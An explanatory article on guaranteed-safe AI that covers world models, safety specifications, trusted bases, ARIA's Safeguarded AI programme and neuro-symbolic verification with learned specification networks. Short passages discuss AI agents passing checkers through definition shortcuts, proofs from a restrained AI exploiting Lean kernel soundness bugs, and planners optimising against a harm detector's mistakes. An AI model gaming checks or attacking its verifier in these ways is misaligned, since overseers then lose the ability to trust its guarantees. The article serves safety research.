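# Learned components in guaranteed-safe AI and the problem of trusting their specifications

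## What does guaranteed-safe AI promise, and what does the promise rest on?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for deploying an AI system only when it comes with a mathematical guarantee about its behaviour, either a proof that it will stay within agreed limits or a proven upper limit on the chance that it won't. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). This position paper, whose seventeen authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, draws together research agendas that several of them had been pursuing separately. They trace the basic architecture to a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961.

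The paper argues that AI should develop as older engineering fields did. According to the paper, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. It proposes that powerful AI systems meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, with the burden of proof on the developer.

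The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has run a programme along these lines since mid-2024. The programme originally aimed, among other things, to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judges timely international agreement on this less likely than before. The programme now focuses on tools that let AI agents produce formally verified work at scale, with cybersecurity as the first application.

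### The three parts

Each proposal needs three things besides the AI system. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs would affect the world. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does.

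In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, the AI system is a policy $\pi$, a rule that takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model $M$ takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because some uncertainties have no agreed odds. A modeller who has no idea how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road can include both possibilities without assigning a probability to either. The specification $S$ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier $V_S$ computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if $V_S(\pi, M)$ lies in some permissible set. If the value were the probability of a collision in a year of driving, the permissible set might be everything below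 one in a million.

Without the symbols, the guarantee always has the same form: *the system meets specification S relative to model M*.

Because the guarantee is relative to $M$, its proof is only a proof about $M$. If real drivers do things that $M$ leaves out, the car may still crash even though the proof is correct. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), a paper on logic and computer security, makes the same point about software. The proof concerns a model of execution, and we must also assume that the model matches the machine, which mathematics can't establish. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to allow too many possibilities rather than too few. Critics doubt that anyone can do this outside narrow domains.

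Leaving out the world model would avoid the difficulty, but the verifier could then check only how outputs relate to inputs ("given this picture, the network issues a braking command"). It could not check how outputs relate to outcomes ("the car does not hit anyone"), and most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes.

All this work removes the need to understand the AI system's internals. The system can be an opaque neural network trained by any method, as long as the verifier approves every output before it reaches the world.

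### Proofs, bounds and certificates

Developers who rely on testing instead try many inputs, often with "red teams" who attack the system on purpose, and fix what goes wrong. This finds real faults but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Even when testing finds no faults, the conclusion depends on assumptions. A car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles, provided conditions on the road stay the same. But other drivers may well become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they are used to them.

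A *proof* covers every input within its scope, including the ones nobody thought to try. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, give robustness as a standard example. Let $f$ be a network that classifies pictures, $x^*$ one particular picture, and $d$ a measure of how far apart two pictures are. The network is robust at $x^*$ if, for every picture $x$,

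$$d(x^*, x) \le \varepsilon \text{ implies } f(x^*) = f(x).$$

In words, no change to $x^*$ smaller than $\varepsilon$ alters its classification. Infinitely many pictures lie that close to $x^*$, so testing cannot cover them all. A solver can instead analyze the network's arithmetic symbolically and either find a picture that breaks the rule or prove that none exists.

A *probabilistic bound* is a weaker result, a proof that the chance of failure is at most some stated number. The bound must be sound, meaning that the true chance, again relative to the world model, never exceeds that number. An outright proof of safety is the case where the number is zero. Where a bound cannot be proved, Dalrymple and colleagues accept estimates that converge on a sound bound as computing time grows.

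A *certificate* is an object that establishes a property and is hard to find but easy to check. Ammann's main example is the Lyapunov function, which engineers use to show that a system settles down. It generalises the energy of a pendulum with friction: it assigns a number to each state, lowest at the resting point, and the number falls along every path the system can take. Anyone who has the function can check this without following each path. Ammann argues that for a system with a neural controller, writing a Lyapunov function by hand is hopeless but training one is tractable.

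Certificates also help when a search is too large for anyone to follow. In *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels*, Harder (2020) studied sorting networks, which are fixed lists of compare-and-swap steps that put any input of a given length in order. Harder used a heavy parallel computation to show that a network for 11 inputs needs at least 35 comparisons. So that nobody would have to trust that computation, Harder had the program write out a derivation of the result and ran it through a separate checker, which had itself been proved correct in a machine-checked proof.

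This is why the approach suits AI that is capable but unreliable. The AI can search for a proof by any means, and a small checker checks what it finds. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes researchers giving most of the proof work to AI agents without having to trust the agents' output. The researchers still had to declare a page of assumptions, including that the compiler and the formal descriptions of the hardware were correct and that the specification matched the published standard.

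### What a proved sorting program still depends on

Such a list describes the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee itself does not check. The term comes from computer security, where John Rushby introduced the concept in 1981, according to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of formally verified software. An ordinary program that sorts numbers, with a machine-checked proof that it sorts them correctly, shows what belongs in the trusted base.

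A guarantee that a program sorts correctly depends first on the definition of "sorted". *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of verification techniques, gives the usual two-part definition. Each element of the output must be no greater than the next, and the output must be a permutation of the input, with the same elements occurring the same number of times. People sometimes leave out the second part, but a program that ignores its input and returns a row of zeros meets the first. *The AutoProof Verifier* (2015) describes a 2014 course in which students tried to verify sorting routines. Nearly every group could prove that the output was a sorted list, but the permutation requirement gave them the most trouble. Some groups adjusted their specifications without understanding them until the conditions contradicted each other, so the tool accepted the routines vacuously.

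Experts make mistakes too. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, resolved very quickly. The formal version used whole-number division by mistake, which turned $n^{3/2}$ into $n^1$, so the result concerned a statement nobody had intended. Sometimes an AI finds a gap between the formal and intended statements itself. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in one swarm of research agents, 34 of 71 tasks passed the checker through a shortcut in a definition, without a real proof.

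The sorting proof also depends on the proof checker. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel makes the final check. A *soundness bug* in the kernel lets someone prove the statement "False", from which every other statement follows. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration in Lean, called such bugs rare but not unknown. They became more common in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a release note from 28 July, describes one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. Seven weeks later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced fixes for three more, which testers had found with adversarial AI. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proving, emphasizes a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers,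 that the kernel had accepted as valid.

Lean's maintainers fixed the bugs, and an independent checker called nanoda did not share the one from July. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the July bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. An honest mathematician would probably never trigger either by accident. The bugs matter when the proof's author is trying to cheat, and guaranteed-safe AI has to allow for that because the proof may come from the system the verifier is meant to restrain. So "no need to trust the AI's output" holds only to the extent that the checker can withstand an AI that attacks it.

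Even if the kernel were perfect, we would still have to trust the logic it implements. As *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* explains, one can prove a theory consistent in a stronger theory, but proving that stronger theory consistent takes a still stronger one, and so on without end.

The guarantee also depends on how the program is compiled and run, because the proof is usually about source code and the computer runs the compiler's output. CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code does. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) is devoted to what CompCert's users must still take on trust, such as the match between the formal description of the generated code and the platform that runs it. For another verified compiler, *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake*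 (2025) lists the theorem prover, the processor's conformity to its published specification and an unverified linker. It adds that every proof about a real artifact relies on assumptions of this kind.

A well-known case shows how a proof can fail at this level. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained a binary search that Bentley had proved correct and then tested. It computed the midpoint of a range as $(low + high)/2$, which is correct for mathematical integers. But Java's standard integers stop at $2^{31}-1$, so on an array of about a billion elements the sum can overflow and become negative. In the terms of guaranteed-safe AI, the specification was good, but the world model was wrong because it assumed integers have no upper limit. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that the bug went unnoticed for two decades, that Bloch's own version in the Java library had it, and that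 mergesort, a standard sorting method, is open to the same fault.

Proofs are still useful because they narrow down where faults can be, though it is worth knowing exactly which places remain. In the spring of 2026, an AI agent attacked lean-zip, a compression program that other AI agents had written and proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that in 105 million runs, the agent found no memory vulnerability in the verified code. The agent did find a crash in an unverified file reader and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every Lean program relies on.

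As AI takes over the proving, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them. That is tolerable for sorting, because its definition takes only two lines, and a careful reader can see what it requires and notice if half of it is missing.

### The stop sign

Xie and colleagues describe a case where no such two lines exist. A neural network $f$ takes images from a car's front camera and outputs a command for each: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. It must output *decelerate* as soon as a stop sign appears in view. A person can easily follow this rule, but proving that $f$ obeys it requires stating it as a condition on the network's inputs and outputs. The output condition is simply that the command is *decelerate*. The input is a long list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each pixel, and the condition has to pick out exactly those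 lists that show a stop sign.

A condition on pixels that identifies stop signs would have to capture every position, shape, orientation and colour in which a stop sign can appear. Requiring a patch of red pixels above a certain size would accept a red van or a sunset, and miss a sign at dusk, when its red is nearly black. Requiring eight straight edges would miss a sign seen from an angle or behind a branch. Each fix creates new exceptions. Xie and colleagues argue that people cannot write such a condition, because if they could, they could program a detector directly from it and would not need machine learning.

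That argument doesn't rule out a condition on pixels that identifies stop signs. In a sense every trained detector is such a condition, an enormous formula that takes pixel values and returns yes or no. But people lack a formula that they could write down from their own understanding of stop signs and then read and check. Robustness is no substitute, because it requires only that similar pictures get the same answer, and a network that accelerates at every stop sign could meet that requirement.

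A trained detector is already a formula, so it could be used in a formal rule. We could train a second network, $g$, to recognise stop signs, and use its output in place of the words "there is a stop sign in view". Xie and colleagues call $g$ a *specification network*, and $f$, the network whose behaviour is to be proved acceptable, the *network under verification*. The rule is then that whenever $g$ outputs "yes", $f$ must output "decelerate". Both halves of the rule are now mathematical, so a verifier can try to prove it.

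The trusted base has changed, however. The sorting program had a two-line definition, whereas the car's specification relies on $g$, a mass of numbers produced by training. The proof would establish that the car slows whenever $g$ classifies a picture as containing a stop sign, but not that the classification is correct. Testing $g$ on labelled photographs would help, but a guarantee is supposed to be stronger than testing. A guarantee for $g$ would need its own specification of which pictures contain a stop sign, and nobody could write that definition in the first place. A third network could stand in for the definition, but it would raise the same problem. In this *regress of specifications*, a learned part of a specification needs its own specification, which may also be learned.

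## Which parts of these proposals are learned?

A stop-sign detector brings learning into the specification, but trained networks can also enter a guarantee elsewhere. The AI system being verified is usually a neural network. A second AI may have produced the world model, and a third may have searched for the proof. The verifier should reject a system that behaves badly, and a sound proof checker should reject a faulty proof. Mistakes in the world model or the specification do more damage because no comparable check catches them, since the verifier assumes both are correct.

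Dalrymple and colleagues sort the options for the world model and the safety specification into numbered levels, by "how much safety they would grant if successfully implemented". They rank verifiers in the same way, from no guarantee up to a proof short enough for people to read. Because this criterion assumes success, the levels don't reflect how likely an option is to be implemented successfully, or whether anyone could tell if it had been.

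### World models

| Level | World model | What is learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | Everything, and nobody has written it down |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The whole model |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, which people test against models that humans have made | The generator, and so the models and their probabilities |
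| 3 | One or more causal models that human experts have fully audited | Possibly the draft |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Possibly the draft |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing |

A causal model describes what would happen if someone intervened, not only which things tend to occur together. A black-box simulator trained on traffic video might predict the next few seconds very well, but nobody could look inside it to find its assumptions about wet roads. A level 2 generator of causal models would produce explicit models, such as one in which rain lengthens the braking distance by some amount, and attach a probability to each. People could then check whether it assigns enough probability to the models in the scientific literature. Passing that test would show that the generator can account for known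 science, but would be much weaker evidence about how it handles situations for which scientists have no model.

At level 3, experts read the models themselves. At level 4, a proof must show that each model is a *sound overapproximation* of the physics, which means that the model may be simpler but allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

Level 0 has no world model because nobody has stated the assumptions. Level 5 also lacks one, but there the specification must hold in every possible world, so no assumptions are needed. No car could meet a specification about crashes at level 5, because in some possible world the brake pedal makes the car go faster. Claims that can hold in every world are mostly about the system's own outputs, for example that a program sorts correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within one system, with the strictest treatment for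 parts such as sensors and weaker models for anything social.

Learning is hard to avoid even near the top of the paper's scale. Engineers write models by hand for aircraft controllers and epidemics, and the paper places such models at level 4 or 5. That seems too high, since nobody derives an epidemic simulator from physics, and level 3 would better fit the paper's own definitions. According to the paper, hand-written models may never be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, and a machine must then learn or generate the models. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic to humans depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply, so someone has to infer them from data.

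People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest that the verifier instead prove safety for every way people might behave. This removes the need for a learned model of people, but it makes the system more cautious. If any pedestrian might leap into the road, a car is provably safe only if it crawls. Someone will want to narrow the set to what pedestrians plausibly do, and the evidence for that again comes from data.

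### Specifications

| Level | Specification | What is learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A pool of human judges who go by intuition and preference | Nothing |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | The meaning of every rule |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Nothing |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top, with uninterpreted neural networks standing for some human concepts | The meaning of those concepts |
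| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people audit | The draft |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | Nothing |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | Left open |

The stop-sign rule belongs at level 4. Its "whenever ... then" is ordinary logic, and a neural network defines "stop sign". Ranking it above a hand-written rule may seem odd, because a hand-written rule contains nothing opaque.

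The order does follow from the criterion. Hand-written rules might require the car to stay below a certain speed and keep two metres from any obstacle. A car could obey both and still drive through stop signs. Neural terms let the specification include rules about stop signs, ambulances and school crossings. If the networks recognise these things correctly, a car that meets the richer specification is safer than one that meets only the hand-written rules.

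The logic at the top also helps, because it keeps the structure of a level 4 rule fixed, so only particular words depend on training. Engineers can test the stop-sign network by itself and replace it if it does badly. When a black-box AI interprets rules in ordinary language, by contrast, any part of any rule may change meaning from one case to the next.

The order is therefore right as a ranking of what people would like to have, but it is a poor guide to what they should trust. A reader can judge a hand-written rule by reading it, but whether a level-4 specification has been "successfully implemented" depends on networks that the guarantee does not cover. Suppose a proof shows that the car ignores at most one in a million of the signs its detector recognises, but in tests the detector misses one sign in a thousand. Then the best anyone can promise for real signs is roughly one failure in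 a thousand, and that figure comes from the tests, not the proof.

The one-in-a-thousand figure may not be reliable either. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A measure of harm may match human judgement closely in normal situations but differ from it when a capable system optimises against that measure. A planner that searches thousands of actions for one that a harm-detecting network accepts is, in effect, also searching for the network's mistakes. Hand-written rules also have gaps that a planner can exploit, but people can at least read the rules and look for those gaps.

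Level 4 also covers some very different specifications, such as "never do anything that network $H$ classifies as harmful". The only logic in this rule is the word "never", and $H$ decides what counts as harmful. This is barely distinguishable from asking a black-box AI to interpret the sentence "do no harm", which would be level 2. How much a specification leaves to its networks probably matters more than its level number.

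A specification can include both kinds of rule. It can require the car to keep its distance and to slow down whenever the detector reports a stop sign. If the detector is bad, the proof about distance still holds. This approach would suit Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle, which has a "rulebook" of ranked rules for the scenarios its designers planned for and a smaller core specification that a backup system maintains outside those scenarios. It would be sensible to write the core by hand and allow learned terms only in the rulebook.

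Keeping learning out of the specification can also move it into the world model. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so a rule about actual harm needs a very detailed world model, which somebody would have to learn from data. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. That requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which is difficult for black-box models.

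### Where four programmes put the learning

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA contains a specification that helps in comparing programmes. Slightly abbreviated, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\big[\exists v:\ \mathrm{Harmed}(v)(W_{\mathrm{AI}}(\omega)) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{Harmed}(v)(W_{\mathrm{nothing}}(\omega))\big] < 10^{-4}.$$

Here $\omega$ specifies everything unknown, such as the weather and what other drivers do. According to the world model, $W_{\mathrm{AI}}(\omega)$ is what happens if the AI controller acts, and $W_{\mathrm{nothing}}(\omega)$ is what happens if it does nothing. The formula requires a chance below one in 10,000 that the AI harms somebody who would otherwise have been fine. The controller, the world model $W$ and the meaning of "Harmed" could each be learned, and research programmes differ in which of them they learn.

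Bengio's programme learns a probability for each candidate world model, or theory. Given data $D$, Bayesian reasoning assigns each theory $T$ a posterior probability $P(T \mid D)$. Calculating the posterior exactly takes far too much computation, so Dalrymple and colleagues describe training a large neural network to estimate it and to draw theories from it. Many machine-learning methods are confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, whereas a spread of theories includes those that the data have not ruled out. Bengio hopes to use this spread to derive a bound on the chance of harm. People may be able to read individual theories, particularly if training favours ones that can be translated into ordinary language and back intact. But the probabilities still come from a network, and if it wrongly gives a theory a negligible probability, that theory would have little effect on any estimate of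 risk. More training should bring the network closer to the true posterior. Dalrymple and colleagues place the approach at level 2, or level 4 if the model passes additional checks.

A second approach has language models write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, which is code that makes random choices, so that running it many times shows how likely each outcome is. The learned system writes the program but is not part of it. The program might state how often pedestrians cross and how hard the brakes grip, and an expert can dispute each line. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be fairly readable, because the language models learned from code that people wrote. They see predictive accuracy as a main difficulty. They place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it, so the same program could move up a level without being changed.

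The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro go furthest in removing learned parts. Their *provably compliant systems* start from hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they run on. Sensors, memory devices and processors would each come with a physics-based proof that they meet their specification, including a protocol that reveals tampering. Engineers would then combine these modules into larger systems and prove those compliant too. Neural networks may help during development, but ordinary software would replace them in the finished system or its key modules. An AI could write that software directly, or researchers could use interpretability tools to extract the algorithm a network has learned and turn it into code. Producing and verifying models at the level of physics would take immense computation.

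The near-term examples that Dalrymple and colleagues take from this agenda avoid vague concepts. They include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain places, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could compare each order with a list of banned sequences, which requires no learning. To refuse anything dangerous, it would also need some way to judge danger in sequences that nobody had listed.

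ARIA's original plan used AI almost everywhere, but it gave different jobs to AIs of different strength. In the 2024 thesis, models of roughly human-level ability propose "patches" to the world model and the specification, drawing on scientific papers, data and conversations with experts. People review every patch, much as programmers review changes to code. A potentially far more capable AI becomes the controller and looks for the proof. ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals describes this stronger system as unsafe to deploy directly but useful if securely boxed. This division is sensible because a proof checker can catch a false proof, whereas only people can reject a subtly wrong specification, which is harder to do when a more capable AI wrote it.

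Dalrymple's thesis treats the world models as the "root of trust" and says that teams of humans must audit them. A later revision repeats this but also directs the machine-learning work at world models of levels 2 to 4, and level-2 models are not fully audited. The revision also loosens the guarantee. The original called for proved bounds, but the revision accepts estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided the training is adversarial.

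### What became of ARIA's programme

Dalrymple, the programme's director, published the first version of its thesis in February 2024, and ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. One strand was to build languages and tools for writing models and checking proofs, another to do the machine learning, and a third to try the results in practice. The larger hope was that scientists around the world would agree that it was feasible to use advanced AI only inside guaranteed systems, with acceptable drawbacks, and that competing states and companies might then find it rational to accept that restriction. Dalrymple thought this would require a safe route that took under 15 years and delivered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way.

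The plan limited early applications to parts of the world that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", where the difficulty came from the number of components rather than from gaps in the science. Balancing an electricity grid fitted these conditions well. The conditions made it more likely that experts could audit the models, and they ruled out many of the early applications where a learned world model would be hardest to avoid.

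The machine-learning strand never fully started. ARIA's April 2025 call offered £1 million in total to as many as five teams, which would spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. One non-profit would then receive £18 million to do all the work. The deadline for that grant was 1 October 2025. ARIA required unusually strict governance and security, because a method for making AI reliably satisfy a specification would also work for harmful specifications.

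ARIA made no such award. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple from 28 November, explains why. Every frontier model from the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, since many of the capabilities it was meant to build would probably "come online soon by default". Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer that the selection would more likely than not end with no winner. The officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

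The forecast has held up well for proof search, as the AI-written proofs about cryptographic software show. It is less clear that it has held up for world models that experts can audit, which can take a lot of human effort to build. According to ARIA's programme page, one of its application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build a library of models and find promising uses for them.

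ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan was to demonstrate a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface. That made most sense if developers might withhold high-risk AI from open access, but ARIA says the pace of progress had disproved this hypothesis. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, became its director.

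In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann lowered the hopes for agreement on gatekeepers, moved the £18 million into tools and set the new aim of making society more resilient to powerful AI. Because the programme will train no specialised models, it now depends on frontier models that other organisations build. Ammann's approach does not require blind trust in those models, but how much they can help still depends on how reliable and aligned they are. Ammann lists as an open question whether to assume that they will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

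Since then ARIA has committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. On its funding page, ARIA invites more teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate red team will then attack that software. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a cut-off of 31 October 2026 for proposals. The programme's leadership may have changed again, since the newest version of its page lists no programme director and an earlier version listed Ammann.

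Cybersecurity is a good test of how far AI can scale up proof, but a weaker test of whether learned specifications work, because it mostly doesn't need them. People can specify by hand that a program must never read memory outside its own buffers. The world model is largely a description of the processor and of what an attacker can do. Most of the learning is in the AI that writes the code and the proofs, where a checker can catch its mistakes.

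The programme still plans to address harder cases. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes continuing theoretical work on languages for world models, probabilistic specifications and neural controllers. As the tools mature, Ammann wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and lists robots in human environments among the possible applications. The specification for a robot that works around people will need terms like "person" and "injury". The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, and Ammann expects others to produce its most important applications after that.

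## How can a neural network be part of a formal specification?

A solver can treat a trained network as a long arithmetic expression, and one formula can contain two such expressions. Xie and colleagues use this fact in their method, neuro-symbolic verification. They encode a whole stop-sign detector $g$ in the specification, neuron by neuron, instead of describing stop signs in logic. The formula also contains the whole network under verification, $f$. A solver then searches for an image on which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ doesn't brake.

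Standard verification tools handle one network at a time. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the usual form of the problem: for every input $x$ that meets a condition $P$, the output must meet a condition $Q$.

$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

Here $P$ has to be a simple formula about numbers, such as "no pixel differs from this photograph by more than $\varepsilon$". Nobody can write "contains a stop sign" as such a formula. Xie and colleagues keep the specification's overall form but let its conditions refer to the outputs of other networks.

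### The assertion language

They write these properties in a small language, NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language). It borrows its layout from Hoare logic, a standard notation for reasoning about programs:

$$\{\text{precondition}\}\quad \text{assignments}\quad \{\text{postcondition}\}$$

The precondition restricts the inputs, the assignments run the networks and name their outputs, and the postcondition states what must then be true. The stop-sign rule becomes

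$$\{x_1 = x_2\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1)\ \wedge\ y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2)\quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}.$$

The precondition ensures that both networks receive the same picture.

A property can use several specification networks, and it can use the same network twice. A robustness property, for example, compares the output of $f$ on a fixed picture with its output on an altered version of that picture. A fairness property requires $f$ to give the same output for two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature, such as a person's sex.

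### Turning neurons into constraints

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, adds a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Most verifiers concentrate on functions made of straight pieces, above all the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If $s$ is the sum and $t$ the neuron's output, the neuron obeys

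$$s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b, \qquad (s \le 0 \rightarrow t = 0)\ \wedge\ (s > 0 \rightarrow t = s).$$

Joining the constraints for all of $f$'s neurons with "and" gives a formula $\varphi_f$. It is true exactly when its variables have the values that $f$ would compute. The same procedure turns $g$ into $\varphi_g$, and the property becomes

$$(\text{precondition} \wedge \varphi_f \wedge \varphi_g) \rightarrow \text{postcondition}.$$

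This must hold for all values of the variables. Solvers work by looking for a single example, so the verifier gives them the negation:

$$\text{precondition} \wedge \varphi_f \wedge \varphi_g \wedge \neg\,\text{postcondition}.$$

Any solution is a counterexample, and its input variables are the pixels of an offending picture. If there is no solution, the property holds for every input. So $f$ has the property if and only if the negated formula is *unsatisfiable*. (Theorem 1 in the paper has "satisfiable" at this point, which is a slip. The paper's earlier explanation of the method has it the right way round.)

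### An example with one neuron per network

Suppose the camera delivers a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, the redness of the view. The detector $g$ computes $G = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ and outputs "yes" if $G \ge 0.1$. The controller $f$ computes $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ and brakes if $F \ge 0.4$. A violation is an $x$ for which $G \ge 0.1$ but $F < 0.4$.

Each ReLU is either off (its output is zero) or on (its output equals its sum). Once the solver has assumed one or the other for every neuron, only linear inequalities remain, and those are easy. Two neurons give four combinations:

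| $g$'s neuron | $f$'s neuron | What a violation requires | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off or on | $G = 0$ and $G \ge 0.1$ | No |
| on | off | $x > 0.5$ and $x \le 0.5$ | No |
| on | on | $x \ge 0.6$ and $x < 0.7$ | Yes |

The solver might return $x = 0.65$. At that input, $G$ is 0.15, so the detector outputs "yes", but $F$ is only 0.3 and the car drives on.

Suppose an engineer retrains the controller to compute $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 0.8)$. With both neurons on, a violation needs $x \ge 0.6$ and $x < 0.6$. With only $g$'s neuron on, it needs $x > 0.5$ and $x \le 0.4$. Neither is possible, so the solver has proved, without trying any particular value, that the rule holds for every $x$ from 0 to 1.

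Larger networks follow the same scheme but have far more combinations. Two networks with 30 ReLUs each have $2^{60}$ together, about a billion billion. Solvers skip most of them because a contradiction in one neuron rules out every combination that includes it, which is also why the table needs only three rows. A common alternative gives each ReLU an extra variable that must be 0 or 1, for off or on, and passes the problem to a general optimiser. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) uses this encoding.

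Xie and colleagues built their verifier on Marabou, an existing tool for single networks. They extended its input language and added bookkeeping to track which network each variable belongs to, but left the core almost unchanged. The core needs no information about which network is the specification, so a counterexample shows only that $f$ and $g$ disagree. At $x = 0.65$, the controller may be braking too late or the detector may be reacting to a brick wall, and a person has to look at the picture to find out which.

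### What the experiments found

The experiments used two standard image datasets: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), from which the researchers took ten of the 43 types of sign. They tested three properties.

- **Class.** Whenever $g$, a detector for one class, outputs "yes", $f$ must choose that class. This is the stop-sign rule with a label in place of the braking command.
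- **Confidence.** Whenever an input looks realistic and $f$ assigns it to a given class, $f$'s confidence must exceed a threshold. Here $g$ is an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. It does this well for inputs like its training data and badly for others, so a large error suggests an unrealistic input.
- **Equivalence.** Two networks, possibly of different designs, must give nearly the same outputs on every input.

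The researchers describe the confidence property as requiring $f$ to classify realistic inputs correctly and with high confidence, but their formula requires only high confidence. A network that confidently mistakes every 3 for an 8 would therefore satisfy it. A specification of sorting has the same sort of gap if it doesn't require the output to be a permutation of the input.

The networks were tiny: none had more than 105 hidden neurons (those between input and output), and the traffic-sign detectors had 15. To keep the problems tractable, the researchers shrank the signs to 16×16 pixels and, for the confidence property, the digits to 14×14. The traffic-sign networks had 256 inputs, one per pixel, so they did not use colour.

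There were 2,200 tasks, each limited to 30 minutes on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Of these, 2,000 were for the confidence property, because the researchers tried 200 combinations of thresholds.

| Property | MNIST digits | GTSRB traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Class | One timeout, otherwise counterexamples | Proved for every network |
| Confidence | Counterexamples only | Counterexamples only |
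| Equivalence | Counterexamples only | Counterexamples only |

The failures are weak evidence against the method, because nobody had trained these networks to satisfy the properties. The aim was to show that existing tools can check such properties at all, and the tools produced a definite result in all but one case.

The autoencoder also seems to make the counterexamples more useful. When Xie and colleagues repeated the confidence test on the digit networks without it, the counterexamples were often random noise, and they couldn't find one that resembled the original digits. The paper shows two counterexamples found with the autoencoder, which they consider much more meaningful. They judged this by eye on selected pictures, but the reasoning is sound, because an engineer can do little with a counterexample in which $f$ misbehaves on noise that no camera will ever record.

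### Could the positive proofs be empty?

The only positive results are the 50 proofs for traffic signs, which cover ten classes with five separately trained pairs of networks each. These results are surprisingly good, because the class property has no real precondition and so covers every possible combination of pixel values, including noise. It would be odd if two separately trained networks agreed on all the noise that the detector accepts. On the digits, the verifier found a disagreement in every task it finished.

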